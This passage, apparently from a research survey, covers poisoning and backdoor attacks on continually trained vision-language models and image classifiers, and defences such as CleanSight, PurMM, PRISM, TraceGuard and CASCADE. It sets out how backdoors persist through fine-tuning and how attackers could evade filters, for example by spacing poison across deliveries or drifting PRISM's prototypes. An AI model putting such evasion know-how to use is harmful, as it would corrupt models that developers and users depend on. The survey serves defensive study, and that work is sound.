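Many filters rely on poison being rare. This is plausible for a web crawl with thousands of contributors, but one supplier may provide most of the data for a small task. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, using ordinary image corruptions such as blur, which damage accuracy without planting a backdoor.

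Corrupting every image of one class in the third task of Split CIFAR-10 reduced the final accuracy of a model trained with Learning without Forgetting from 62% to 44% on the earlier tasks and from 64% to 50% on the later ones. When a model was trained on all ten classes together, the same corruption changed accuracy on the other tasks by less than one percentage point. The developer may not notice the damage in time, because the validation images usually come from the same supplier and have the same corruption.

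The defence evaluates each task as a whole. The developer saves the model, trains it on the new task, and measures how much the activations have changed across the layers. If the change exceeds a threshold taken from an early task assumed to be clean, the developer restores the saved model and skips the new task. The developer can therefore undo a mistaken update, which is unusual in continual learning.

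In tests where 8% of tasks were poisoned, the detector caught 80% of attacks that corrupted every class and 60% of those that corrupted half. Its overall accuracy was 92.3% in the first case and 86.2% in the second, but a detector that never flagged a task would score 92%. The figures imply that it also rejected about 7% and 12% of the clean tasks. Pawlak and colleagues didn't test backdoors, and a backdoor that leaves ordinary behaviour intact might change the activations much less than blur does.

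### Models that learn from images and text

The closest multimodal work is an attack, *Anchoring Bias* (Luo and Shu, 2026), which backdoors vision-language models so that they become less accurate for one demographic group when a trigger is present. The paper assumes that the attacker publishes the backdoored model and that a user then fine-tunes it on a series of clean tasks.

On HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion images, the accuracy gap between the groups on triggered inputs was still above 27 points after two rounds of further training. With two earlier attacks of the same kind, the gap fell to single digits. Without the trigger, accuracy stayed above 95% and the gap was below 1.5 points, so a routine fairness audit would probably miss the attack. Two standard defences reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Experience replay made it stronger, which agrees with what Cui and colleagues found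 when they replayed clean text.

Luo and Shu show that backdoors can persist in continually trained vision-language models, but they don't test a filter for poisoned data in later tasks. Lin and colleagues suggest extending their method to multimodal models in future work, but much of it would need replacing. A web caption or a free-form answer has no class, so there is no list of permitted labels, no median class size and no obvious set of images to divide in two. Recovery would require generating a new answer, as BYORn does, instead of assigning a pseudo-label. The frozen encoder would be easy to keep, but Jian and Yang's attack on preference data shows that frozen CLIP encoders can give poisoned images ordinary embeddings.

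## Guarding a deployed model that adapts to its inputs: PRISM

A defender who missed the poison during training can still try to stop the trigger once the model is in use. The term "online defence" covers two approaches. Some defences, such as CleanSight and PurMM, check or clean each input separately while every part of the system stays fixed, so a mistake on one image does not affect the next. Others, such as PRISM, keep learning from the inputs they receive. This lets them adjust to new conditions, but it also gives anyone who sends inputs some influence over the defence.

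### Removing the image tokens that attract attention

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, present CleanSight, which cleans images sent to a backdoored vision-language model. They found that flipping, shrinking and rotating the image barely weakened a backdoor in LLaVA, but spreading the model's attention evenly over the image tokens removed it, even with the trigger still in the image.

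In the backdoored models they studied, a triggered image draws attention away from the user's text. CleanSight measures this for each attention head $h$ in layer $\ell$ as

$$S^{\ell,h}=\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{image}}\alpha^{\ell,h}_j}{\sum_{j\in\text{prompt}}\alpha^{\ell,h}_j}$$

where $\alpha^{\ell,h}_j$ is the attention that the head gives to token $j$. Before deployment, the defender records these ratios in three middle layers for 200 clean inputs. CleanSight then flags any input whose ratios lie further from the clean average than those of 99% of the clean inputs. In a flagged input, it finds every image token that receives more than a small fixed amount of attention from any head, and stops the later layers from attending to those tokens.

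Unlike BYE's attention entropy, the ratio can also reveal a trigger that covers the whole picture. Across six attacks and four datasets, CleanSight reduced the ASR from at least 92% to at most 4.7%. Half of the fine-tuning data was poisoned in these tests. When only 1% was poisoned, the ASR stayed below 3%. Attackers who trained the backdoor to hide its attention pattern succeeded at most 7.4% of the time. Clean scores usually changed by a few points. The largest losses came with the VLOOD attack, where the score fell from 66.5 to 53.3 on one question-answering dataset and from 104.2 to 85.9 on one captioning dataset.

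PurMM needs no clean inputs. In each layer, it groups the image tokens by how much attention they receive and picks the group that receives the most. It then sets to zero the vectors of the tokens picked in the deeper half of the model, along with those of any tokens from shallower layers that lie next to them, and has the model answer again.

Jiang and colleagues tested PurMM with a small black square like the one in BYE's tests. On ScienceQA with LLaVA, the attack success rate fell from 99.6% to 0.8%, and accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.4% to 83.9%. PurMM was less effective on InternVL2.5, where the attack still worked 31.5% of the time on IconQA and 27.3% on Flickr30k.

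Some group of tokens always receives the most attention, so PurMM also removes tokens from clean images. This lowered InternVL's clean accuracy on ScienceQA from 97.9% to 90.3%. CleanSight avoids much of this loss by checking each input before pruning. When Zhang and colleagues made it prune every input, the clean score on one dataset fell from 63 to 52. Both methods, like BYE, are unlikely to stop a trigger phrase in the user's question.

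### A vision-language model that checks a classifier

*From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced PRISM, which uses a vision-language model to guard an ordinary image classifier that someone else trained and may have backdoored. The defender has no labelled data and doesn't need to look inside the classifier, but does need a guard that is free of the same backdoor. Xu and colleagues mostly use CLIP as the guard.

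Both models process every image. If CLIP finds enough support for the classifier's label, PRISM returns that label. Otherwise it returns CLIP's own choice.

Using CLIP alone would stop nearly all the attacks, but it would often be less accurate than the classifiers. Its accuracy is 86.7% on CIFAR-10, where the classifiers reach about 92%, and only 25.1% on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, where they reach about 98%. Averaging the two models' outputs still left an average ASR of 75.7% on CIFAR-10, probably because a backdoored classifier is so confident when the trigger is present.

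### Comparing an image with words and with earlier images

PRISM changes neither model's weights. What it updates is a prototype for each class, which is an average of the image vectors accepted for that class so far, and a few statistics that set the threshold. Xu and colleagues call the combination of CLIP and these prototypes a hybrid teacher. Its score for class $k$ is

$$S_k=\lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(z,c_k)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{sim}(z,t_k)$$

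where $z$ is CLIP's vector for the new image, $c_k$ is the prototype and $t_k$ is the vector of a description such as "a photo of a truck". The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5. Before any prototypes exist, PRISM relies on the descriptions alone.

The next step measures how well this score supports the classifier's label, $\hat y$:

$$\Delta=\exp\left(S_{\hat y}-\max_{i\neq\hat y}S_i\right)$$

This margin is above 1 if CLIP and the prototypes also favour $\hat y$, and below 1 if they favour another class. Requiring a margin above 1 would amount to trusting CLIP every time, which would be a poor choice for traffic signs. PRISM therefore compares the margin with those of earlier accepted images in the same class. If these have mean $\mu_k$, standard deviation $\sigma_k$ and skewness $\gamma_k$, the threshold is

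$$\tau_k=\mu_k+\left[\zeta+\frac{\gamma_k}{6}\left(\zeta^2-1\right)\right]\sigma_k,\qquad \zeta=-2$$

PRISM accepts the classifier's label if $\Delta>\tau_k$. If the margins followed a normal bell curve, the skewness would be zero and the threshold would lie two standard deviations below the mean, so PRISM would reject about 2% of clean images. The term with $\gamma_k$, from a formula called the Cornish–Fisher expansion, corrects for a lopsided curve. When the curve has a long tail on the right, few clean images lie far below the mean, so the threshold can be higher. (Xu and colleagues write that raising the threshold reduces false rejections, but under their own rule it increases them.)

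The correction mainly means the defender doesn't have to tune $\zeta$. Without it, the best value was −2 on CIFAR-10 but −3 on traffic signs, and a defender would need labelled data to discover this. With the correction, −2 worked best on every dataset tested. When both versions were tuned, they performed about equally well.

### A patched truck goes through PRISM

Suppose someone sends a photograph of a truck with a patch in the corner, and the patch makes the classifier label the photograph "airplane". CLIP has not learned to associate the patch with airplanes. The following similarities are invented.

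| Class | Similarity to description | Similarity to prototype | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.565 |
| Airplane | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.410 |

The margin for "airplane" is $\exp(0.410-0.565)=0.86$. If the airplanes accepted so far have a mean margin of 1.12, a standard deviation of 0.06 and a skewness of 0.4, the factor in square brackets is $-2+0.2=-1.8$. The threshold is then $1.12-1.8\times0.06=1.01$, so PRISM rejects "airplane", returns "truck" and doesn't use the image to update anything.

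For the same truck without the patch, the classifier answers "truck". The margin is now $\exp(0.155)=1.17$, and PRISM accepts the label if the threshold for trucks is similar. It then updates the truck prototype:

$$c_k\leftarrow\mathrm{normalise}\left(\frac{N_kc_k+z}{N_k+1}\right)$$

where $N_k$ is the number of trucks accepted earlier. After 99 trucks, the new one has a weight of 1%. PRISM also adds the margin, its square and its cube to running totals, from which it can calculate the mean, standard deviation and skewness. It doesn't need to store any images.

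PRISM adds each accepted image to the prototype of the class the classifier chose. CLIP alone recognizes traffic signs poorly, so the guard learns what each sign looks like largely from the classifier it is checking. This works as long as most accepted labels are correct. Removing online updates raised the average ASR on traffic signs from 3.4% to 23.7%. Keeping the updates but removing the prototypes raised it to 8.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.3% to 84.3%.

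### Attack success, accuracy and cost

Xu and colleagues tested 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training data poisoned, or 50% for attacks that keep the labels correct. The table gives average percentages.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 96.4 |
| CLIP alone | 86.7 | 0.4 |
| Average of CLIP and classifier | 94.7 | 75.7 |
| Refine, the best earlier defence tested | 86.9 | 14.3 |
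| PRISM | 93.2 | 0.8 |

Under PRISM, the ASR was below 1% on average, but GCB, which changes only the training images' labels, still succeeded 4.4% of the time. Refine failed completely against GCB. PRISM's results in this test are all multiples of about 1.1%, which suggests that each attack was tested on only about 90 triggered images, so the true rate could be 2% or 3% even where the reported rate is 0%.

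PRISM rejected 5.8% of the classifier's correct labels on clean CIFAR-10 images, more than the 2% that a bell curve would imply. One likely cause is that PRISM calculates the threshold from accepted images only. Leaving out the lowest margins increases the mean and reduces the spread, which raises the threshold. On CIFAR-10 these false alarms did little damage, because CLIP usually gave the right label too.

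PRISM reduces clean accuracy more on traffic signs. With 1% of the training data poisoned, it cut the average ASR from 79.0% to 3.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 98.0% to 93.4%. A driver-assistance system that misread an extra 5% of signs would be hard to accept, so the defender would need good reason to suspect a backdoor before using PRISM.

PRISM also ran on 17 datasets, including house numbers, food and car models, but with only three of the 11 attacks. With CLIP as the guard, the ASR never exceeded 6.7%. Changes in clean accuracy ranged from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of 33. The largest gains were on a dataset where CLIP was right 97% of the time and the classifier only 65%, so they come from replacing a weak classifier with a better one. The paper gives two versions of these results, with different figures for several datasets, so the individual rows are unreliable.

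Each image took 12.5 milliseconds on an Nvidia A100 graphics card. Larger guards that generate text, such as Qwen2.5-VL, also worked but took longer.

A defender who has the training data may not need an adaptive guard. Xu and colleagues compared PRISM with CGD, their earlier defence, which uses a clean vision-language model during training. CGD matched PRISM's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and had an average ASR of 0.2%. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which doesn't use a clean outside model, averaged 43.7%. Much of PRISM's strength may therefore come from having a clean outside model, regardless of when the defender uses it.

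### From labels to captions

Xu and colleagues also tried PRISM on BLIP, a captioning model. A caption has no class, so they dropped the prototypes and measured only CLIP's similarity between the image and the caption. The similarity averaged 0.31 for clean images and 0.01 for triggered ones. The ASR fell from 100% to 0%, while CIDEr fell only from 62.6 to 61.2.

This was one attack with a fixed target caption unrelated to the picture. Attacks such as Phantasia, which adapt the answer to the image, would leave a much smaller gap. CLIP also can't write captions, so the defender would need another model to write replacements for the rejected ones.

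### If the guard has a backdoor too

PRISM failed, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, when Xu and colleagues gave CLIP the same backdoor as the classifier, with the same trigger and target. If CLIP's backdoor had a different trigger or target, the ASR stayed below 1%, because the two models then disagreed about the triggered image.

An attacker would find it hard to plant matching backdoors in a private classifier and a widely used public model. The risk is greater in specialised fields, where the best guard may come from a small supplier. With CLIP as the guard on a set of microscope images of tissue, the ASR was 3.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 98.7% to 87.9%. Xu and colleagues also tested QuiltNet, a vision-language model trained for this kind of image, after planting the classifier's backdoor in it. Clean accuracy was 96.4%, but the ASR was 98.4%.

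They then used CLIP to check QuiltNet, and the corrected QuiltNet to check the classifier. This gave an accuracy of 95.8% and an ASR of 4.5%. A clean general model can evidently protect a specialist model that knows much more about the subject. However, the result comes from a single dataset, and each image has to pass through three models.

### How unlabelled inputs can corrupt an adapting model

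Other adaptive systems update the deployed model itself. A classifier trained on photographs taken in clear weather may do badly in fog, which test-time adaptation tries to correct. One common method, TENT, makes the model more confident by minimising the average entropy of its predictions on a batch of $B$ images:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{k}p(k\mid x_i)\log p(k\mid x_i)$$

where $p(k\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$ for image $x_i$. The loss falls as the model becomes surer of its answers, whether or not they are right.

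TENT adjusts only the model's normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature by its average and spread over the current batch. One user's images can therefore change the model's answers for another user's images in the same batch, and the weight updates carry over to later batches.

In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) showed early on that attackers could exploit this kind of adaptation. Ten poisoned inputs, sent without labels, reduced one adapting classifier's accuracy from 76.2% to 41.8%. All four adaptation methods they attacked were generally vulnerable. None of the four defences they tried was effective, including adversarial training (training on deliberately altered images) and reducing the number of colour levels in the image.

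That attack damages the model as a whole, which an operator might notice. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack that made a clean classifier behave as if it had a backdoor. The attacker's inputs shared batches with those of other users. The model then gave images with the trigger the attacker's label 67% to 97% of the time, depending on the dataset, trigger and adaptation method. On other images, the overall distribution of its answers stayed close to normal. Filtering the training data could not have prevented this, because that data contained no poison.

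Nguyen and Nguyen tested three kinds of defence:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Ignore inputs on which the model is uncertain | Failed, because the model was surer about the attacker's inputs than about ordinary ones |
| Normalise by the median of the batch instead of the mean | ASR still about 80% |
| Average the weights over many updates | ASR about 13%, rising to about 41% after a simple change to the attack |

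Averaging did best, apparently because it dilutes the effect of any one batch. The modified attack had a more consistent effect from batch to batch, so averaging removed less of it.

### Could an attacker shift PRISM's prototypes?

PRISM is less exposed than these systems because its inputs can't change CLIP's weights or the text descriptions, and because it learns only from images that pass its own check. But all users share the prototypes and thresholds, so an image accepted from one user affects decisions for everyone else.

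Xu and colleagues tested three attack patterns: one in which more than 90% of the images carried the trigger, one that alternated waves of clean and triggered images, and one in which triggered images arrived from the start. In all three, the ASR stayed below 20% and clean accuracy fell by less than 5 points. This is good resistance to such heavy attacks, though much weaker than in the main test, where the ASR was 0.8%.

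Poisoning the first batch made little difference. When every image in the first batch and half of the later stream carried the trigger, the blended attack worked 10.9% of the time, compared with 8.0% after a clean first batch. PRISM could use the text descriptions to reject triggered images before it had any prototypes.

All of these tests used triggers that mislead the classifier but have no effect on CLIP. Images that also mislead CLIP are a greater threat to the prototypes, because PRISM will accept more of them. Xu and colleagues tested one such attack by writing "Plane" in red on pictures of other things. CLIP alone classified these pictures as "airplane" 60.1% of the time, and the attack succeeded against PRISM 15.6% of the time. When PRISM accepts the classifier's false label, it adds a picture of a frog or a cat to the airplane prototype. Xu and colleagues report only an overall success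 rate, so it is unclear whether the attack became more effective as these images accumulated.

Xu and colleagues also blended airplane content into other pictures. At a 30% blend, the ASR under PRISM was 3.3%. At 50% it was 26.7%, but a classifier without a backdoor also labeled 33.6% of those images as airplanes, so they reasonably don't count this as a backdoor. Such images could still affect the prototype if PRISM accepted them.

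None of these tests used images designed to pass the check while gradually moving a prototype, which would be the closest equivalent to Nguyen and Nguyen's attack. The text descriptions should limit the damage. In the truck example, if the airplane prototype had drifted until the patched truck was as similar to it as to the truck prototype, the descriptions alone would still give a margin of $\exp(0.5\times(0.20-0.28))=0.96$, below the threshold of 1.01. But accepted images also set the threshold, so an attacker might be able to lower it. The descriptions offer little protection on traffic signs, where PRISM depends most on its prototypes.

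The timing of an attack also matters, because a prototype gives every accepted image about the same weight. Fifty misleading images make up half of a prototype if they arrive after 50 genuine ones, but only about 1% if they arrive after 5,000. An established prototype therefore shifts slowly, whether the cause is an attack or a real change in the data. If an operator replaces a camera after 10,000 accepted images of a class, the next 1,000 will make up only 9% of the prototype. Giving recent images more weight would help PRISM adjust to the new camera, but it would also give an attacker's latest images more influence.

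## Scoring data when the model is changing and the data arrive in pieces

PRISM scores inputs one at a time and adjusts its thresholds as they arrive, but it protects a classifier with a fixed list of labels and doesn't control what any model learns. A purification step inside training has to control what the protected model learns from captions and free-form answers while that model keeps changing. SafeCLIP and BYORn come closest to this, but both start from a fixed dataset. Nearly all the measurements also come from fixed datasets, so conclusions about streaming data are mostly inferences.

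### Scores from the model in training

Huang and colleagues tested several kinds of score on poisoned versions of CC3M, using a ResNet-50 image encoder. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which a random poisoned pair was scored as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

| Score | When it is available | Patch | Blended picture | Clean-label patch |
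|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, as in Anti-Backdoor Learning | After 10 of 30 epochs | 27.9 | 60.1 | 63.5 |
| Image-caption similarity, as in SafeCLIP | After a six-epoch warm-up | 83.4 | 57.0 | 46.9 |
| Isolation among neighbours (SLOF) | After all 30 epochs | 99.9 | 99.9 | 97.1 |

Anti-Backdoor Learning expects poisoned samples to have a low loss, but early in training the samples with the patch usually had a higher loss than clean ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the score is noisy, because a contrastive loss depends on which other pairs are in the batch. But noise would move the figure towards 50%, and it was 28%. With only 0.01% of the pairs poisoned, the model may take longer to learn the false pairings than the ordinary ones, as Yang and colleagues observed when they developed RoCLIP. The early scores are still unreliable at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, where *When Modalities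 Fail to Tango* reports averages over nine attacks of 58% for the loss and 70% for SafeCLIP's score.

The isolation score is excellent, but it comes too late to protect the encoder that produces it. When Huang and colleagues computed it, the three attacks in the table already succeeded 76% to 100% of the time on that encoder. BYE also depends on a compromised model.

There may be a useful moment in between, when the model can judge captions but hasn't yet learned the poison. SafeCLIP's warm-up is meant to reach it, but it is easy to miss. Bansal and colleagues found that its timing changes with the number of poisoned samples, which a defender doesn't know.

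A developer can avoid the timing problem by training a disposable model on the new data and using it to score that data. For fixed datasets, Huang and colleagues similarly recommend cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 before training the chosen encoder. In continual adaptation, the developer could train a disposable copy of the current model on each new delivery. This would probably work if a single delivery contained enough poison to plant a backdoor. If an attacker spread the poison over several deliveries, each copy might learn too little of the backdoor to expose the poison, while the main model learned from all of it.

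### Scores from a frozen model

TraceGuard, BYORn, PRISM and Lin et al.'s continual defence all score data with a model whose weights never change. Poisoned training data therefore can't corrupt the model, and its scores for data that arrive months apart are comparable. But the model also never learns the trigger, so the isolation score works poorly with it.

None of these studies measured how well a frozen reference holds up as the data change over time. The nearest evidence comes from data that the reference already handles badly. When Xu and colleagues switched off PRISM's online updates, its protection weakened far more on traffic signs, which CLIP recognises poorly, than on CIFAR-10, where the average ASR for patch and blended attacks rose only from 0% to 5.7%. As new products, places and styles of image appear, a stream may contain more data that the reference recognises poorly, and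 its scores would gradually become less reliable than when the developer chose it.

Replacing the reference model with a newer one doesn't reliably help. When Li and colleagues switched TraceGuard's reference from CLIP's ResNet-50 to CLIP's ViT-B/16, a transformer, recall fell from 100% to 1% on BadCLIP++ but rose from 0% to 99.6% on C² Attack, which plants a backdoor by confusing concepts. A developer who upgraded could therefore lose protection against an attack without knowing.

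Using several references and deleting whatever any of them flags would catch more poison, but it could also delete much of the clean data. On Shadowcast, TraceGuard found all of the poison with either OpenCLIP or SigLIP as its reference, but it removed 7% of the clean data with SigLIP and 50% with OpenCLIP.

The reference may also have a backdoor. PRISM fails if its guard shares the classifier's backdoor, which Xu and colleagues consider unlikely without a coordinated attack. But the birthday-cake backdoor appeared in both Huang and colleagues' own model and the released OpenCLIP model without coordination, because both were trained on related web data. A reference is therefore safer if its training data comes from a different source than the data it will score, but this is hard to arrange because most public encoders are trained on web crawls.

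### How many poisoned samples fit in a batch

TraceGuard's features compare each example with the rest of a corpus. A training loop normally has only the current batch in memory. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a batch of 256 pairs contains 0.26 poisoned samples on average. The probability that it contains fewer than two is

$$0.999^{256}+256\times 0.001\times 0.999^{255}\approx 0.774+0.198=0.972$$

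Therefore, 97% of batches contain at most one poisoned sample. Text-Span Frequency can't detect a phrase repeated across poisoned samples in these batches, because the phrase appears at most once in each.

Clean neighbours are also scarce. TraceGuard must compare the patched dog with other dogs to detect it. If 1% of the images in a crawl show dogs, a batch of 256 has two or three. Most of any dog's ten nearest neighbours would then be cats, horses or people, which would give little support to an accurate dog caption.

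Some scores avoid this problem. Huang and colleagues computed theirs in random batches of 2,048, because comparing every pair in a large dataset would take too much computation. Their method worked because poisoned images were scarce within each batch. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a poisoned image has an 81% chance of being the only one in its batch. Its neighbours are then all clean images that lie far away, so it stands out. The scores remained fairly stable up to a poisoning rate of 5%. At 10%, a batch contains about 205 poisoned images, which can be one another's neighbours. Increasing the number of neighbours from 16 to 256 helped considerably, since some of the 256 then have to be clean.

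These measured results depend on an encoder that had already learned to set triggered images apart and on batches drawn at random from the whole dataset, and a stream provides neither. Someone who supplies data in deliveries controls how the poison is spread. They could send 500 poisoned pairs at once, which would make the pairs neighbours and weaken a score based on isolation, or send one a day, which would defeat a score based on repetition. Huang and colleagues suggest treating successive batches as a sliding window and using outlier detectors designed for streams, but they didn't test this.

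### Keeping a queue of earlier examples

The obvious way to give a batch more context is to keep a queue of recent examples in which new ones replace the oldest. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a queue of 65,536 pairs would contain about 66 poisoned samples, enough for a neighbour feature to reveal a pattern. RoCLIP already maintains a similar pool during training, but uses it to find replacement captions rather than to detect poison.

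The queue takes only about 270 megabytes if every image and caption is stored as a vector of 512 four-byte numbers. Comparing a new batch of 256 with the whole queue requires about 34 million similarity calculations, which a graphics card can do quickly. The vectors must come from a frozen encoder. If they came from the model in training, the oldest would have been computed with outdated weights, and distances between old and new vectors would partly measure how much the model had changed.

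Delay is a more serious problem. When the first poisoned samples of an attack arrive, the queue contains none of the others, so they look like unrelated outliers. If the model trains on them immediately, it may have learned from dozens before the pattern shows. A developer could instead hold each pair in the queue, score it again as it leaves and only then train on it. With a queue of this size, training would run 256 batches behind the data. This delay hardly matters for a large training run on stored data, but it could matter for a system that has to adapt within hours.

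An attacker can also spread the poisoned pairs out over time. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, which can be enough to backdoor CLIP, the queue would contain six or seven poisoned pairs, fewer than the ten neighbours TraceGuard examines. At a rate of one in every 65,536, the queue would contain one poisoned pair on average, and 250 would pass through it over 16 million pairs. If the queue were longer, the attacker could space the poisoned pairs further apart.

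Ordinary backdoors tend to fade as a model trains on other data, which works against such an attacker. Whether small, repeated doses of poison can strengthen a backdoor faster than it fades probably depends on the learning rate and on how developers preserve the model's old skills, but none of the studies discussed here measured this. A running count of phrases would help detect repeated wording and could cover years of data without storing the pairs, but there is no equally simple way to count patterns in pixels.

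### A threshold that limits missed poison

Even a good score needs a cut-off, and most of the defences set theirs by a fixed rule or from the distribution of a complete dataset. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (August 2026) takes a stronger approach for CLIP training data with CASCADE, a detector that uses conformal prediction. This statistical method compares a new case with a set of reference cases and limits one kind of error without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution.

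CASCADE works in two stages. In the first, part of an image-captioning model turns each image's CLIP vector into the vector of a caption that would suit the image. CASCADE then calculates how similar the image is to this generated vector and to its actual caption. A large gap between the two similarities makes the pair suspicious. Pairs with clearly small gaps count as clean, and the 100 pairs with the largest gaps become the reference set of presumed poison.

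The second stage judges the remaining pairs by their captions. For a caption $t$ and a reference set $R$ of $q$ captions, the score is the average dissimilarity

$$A(t)=1-\frac{1}{q}\sum_{t'\in R}\mathrm{sim}(t,t')$$

CASCADE calculates the same kind of score, $\alpha_i$, for each reference caption against the other references, and converts the new caption's score into

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:\alpha_i\ge A(t)\}}{1+q}$$

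CASCADE accepts the pair as clean if $p\le\epsilon$. Suppose $q$ is 100, $\epsilon$ is 0.05 and the reference captions are mostly about bananas. If no reference caption is as dissimilar as one about a dog on a beach, $p$ is 1/101, or about 0.01, and CASCADE accepts the pair. If 60 reference captions are at least as dissimilar as a new banana caption, $p$ is about 0.60 and CASCADE flags the pair.

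A poisoned pair that reaches this stage is guaranteed to pass as clean with probability at most $\epsilon$. Statistically, this bound limits false alarms, but the null hypothesis is that the pair is poisoned, so a false alarm means clearing a poisoned pair. The guarantee doesn't limit how many clean pairs the filter deletes, and it doesn't cover poisoned pairs that the first stage has already accepted.

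CASCADE's guarantee limits the share of poisoned pairs it misses, so the number missed can still be large in a big dataset. If 0.5% of 3 million pairs are poisoned, a 5% limit allows 750 to be missed. With 100 reference captions, the strictest usable limit is about 1%, which still allows 150, twice as many as Bansal and colleagues needed for a working backdoor. In practice, CASCADE did much better than its guarantee. Over nine attacks on CC3M, the average ASR fell from 80.4% to 0.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 58.9% to 58.2%. When the cut-off was set to catch every poisoned pair, which requires knowing which pairs are poisoned, CASCADE flagged an average of 5.8% of the clean pairs.

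The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that swapping a new poisoned caption with any of the 100 reference captions would make no statistical difference, as if all were random draws from the same distribution. The new caption's score is then equally likely to take any of the 101 ranks, only five of which lead to acceptance. The paper concedes that the 100 most suspicious pairs aren't random draws, but argues that they come close because 92% to 98% of them were poisoned.

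That purity depends on a large dataset. An update of 10,000 pairs with 0.5% poison contains only 50 poisoned pairs, so at least half of the reference set would be clean. A typical clean caption would then be less dissimilar than about 25 of the references, giving a $p$ of about 0.26, and CASCADE would flag it. If the clean references are typical of clean data, only about a tenth of the clean pairs in the second stage would pass at the 5% level. A smaller reference set would be purer, but it needs at least 19 captions to make a 5% level possible.

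### When new data look like poison

Keeping the reference set from an earlier, larger dataset would avoid the small-sample problem but break exchangeability. If the old references are about bananas and the next attack targets airplanes, the new poisoned captions are unlike the references, so they get a low $p$ and pass as clean. CASCADE did handle three targets at once, with a detection score (the measure in the first table) of 98% or higher for every attack, but all the targets were present when it chose its references. The paper states that the method doesn't carry over directly to continual learning.

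New domains could also cause trouble in the first stage, because the captioning component was trained on COCO's everyday photographs. Using other captioning models made no difference on CC3M, and CASCADE also worked on three other photographic datasets, but the paper doesn't test specialised images. If a hospital's X-rays entered the stream, the generated captions would probably be poor, which would make the gaps large and fill the reference set with clean X-rays. CASCADE would then probably flag captions that resemble radiology reports and accept captions about bananas.

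TraceGuard's results are evidence that varied clean data can look poisoned to a filter. In Li and colleagues' mixture of clean sources, TraceGuard removed 41% of the CC3M pairs, compared with 5% when it filtered the same pairs alone. It also removed 26% of CIRR, an image-retrieval dataset in the mixture.

This suggests scoring each source in a data stream separately, so that a pair is ranked only against others from the same source. But a small new source may have too few examples to find neighbours or produce a reliable ranking. An attacker who controls a whole source could also make the poisoned pairs look normal for that source.

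PRISM instead updates its threshold as data arrive, using a running average of its margins for each class. It phases in its correction for lopsided data over roughly the first 100 samples to avoid erratic thresholds at the start. Even when triggered images outnumbered clean ones 50 to 1, the ASR was only about 12%.

Much of this resistance comes from updating only on accepted inputs, but that rule could also make a filter reject most of a clean new domain. Suppose a training filter accepts captions by their similarity to the image. Past accepted pairs have an average similarity of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.03, and the threshold is two standard deviations below the average, at 0.24. A clean new domain arrives with an average of 0.20 and the same spread. About 9% of its pairs pass, and because these are the ones most like the old data, the threshold barely moves. PRISM can fall back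 on CLIP's answer when it rejects an image, but a training filter that rejected clean pairs would keep the model from learning the domain the developer wanted to add. Updating on rejected pairs as well would fix this but would let an attacker lower the threshold.

When a filter starts rejecting far more pairs than usual, a person could examine a sample of the rejected pairs and approve or discard the new domain. None of the defences here includes this step, but a sudden rise in rejections is easy to detect without knowing the trigger.

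### Filtering the same data again

On a fixed dataset, the developer pays for false removals once. TraceGuard's loss of 5% to 10% on clean data from a single source is usually tolerable when there is plenty of fresh data. A replay buffer is different, because the same examples stay in it from one update to the next. If a filter runs over the buffer before each of ten updates and its errors are independent from pass to pass, the share of the original clean examples that survives is

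$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60\qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.90^{10}\approx 0.35$$

This is a calculation from single-pass results, and how realistic it is depends on the type of threshold. With a frozen encoder and a fixed cut-off on each example's own score, an example gets the same score every time, so a second pass removes nothing new. With a quota, the loss occurs even without independent errors. A filter that deletes the most suspicious 5% of the remaining examples on each pass keeps about 60% of the buffer after ten passes, however clean the buffer is.

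TraceGuard is closer to a quota, because its percentiles rank examples relative to each other. Once it deletes the most unusual examples, others move into the top tenth of each ranking. It also deletes something every time it runs. Even at its smallest starting fraction of 1%, ten passes would leave about 90% of the buffer.

The losses wouldn't be evenly spread. In clean CC3M data, TraceGuard removed 43% of the examples that ranked in the top tenth on at least three of its six features, compared with 3% of those that ranked there on none. If each pass removed the same percentages of the remaining examples, ten passes would leave 0.3% of the first group and 75% of the second. A replay buffer often needs unusual examples most, because the new data are unlikely to contain anything similar. But in COCO's validation images, TraceGuard removed slightly fewer of the examples that ranked highly on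 several features.

The simplest remedy is to score each example once, when it enters the buffer, and store the result. Lin and colleagues' method also filters each task only once, before training on it. But a poisoned example that passes is replayed at every later update, which may preserve its backdoor.

Rescoring can catch poisoned samples that the first pass missed, but only if the second pass can make a different decision. A filter with 90% recall catches 99% of the poison in two passes if its errors are independent, but still only 90% if it misses the same samples each time. Using a different encoder would make the errors more independent, including those on clean examples, so the number of clean examples lost would be closer to the calculation above.

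## Acting on flagged data during training: removal, rewriting, cost and repair

After a filter flags an example, the developer still has to decide what the model should learn from it. The main options all fit one formula. If $\ell$ is the training loss on one example, the model minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i w_i\,\ell(x_i',y_i')$$

where $w_i$ is the example's weight, $x_i'$ its image (with the question, if there is one) and $y_i'$ its caption or answer. Removal sets the weight to 0, and down-weighting sets it between 0 and 1. Rewriting keeps the weight at 1 but changes the answer or the image. Quarantine sets the weight to 0 for now and stores the example for later review.

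| Action | Clean example flagged by mistake | Backdoor already learned | Rare but genuine example |
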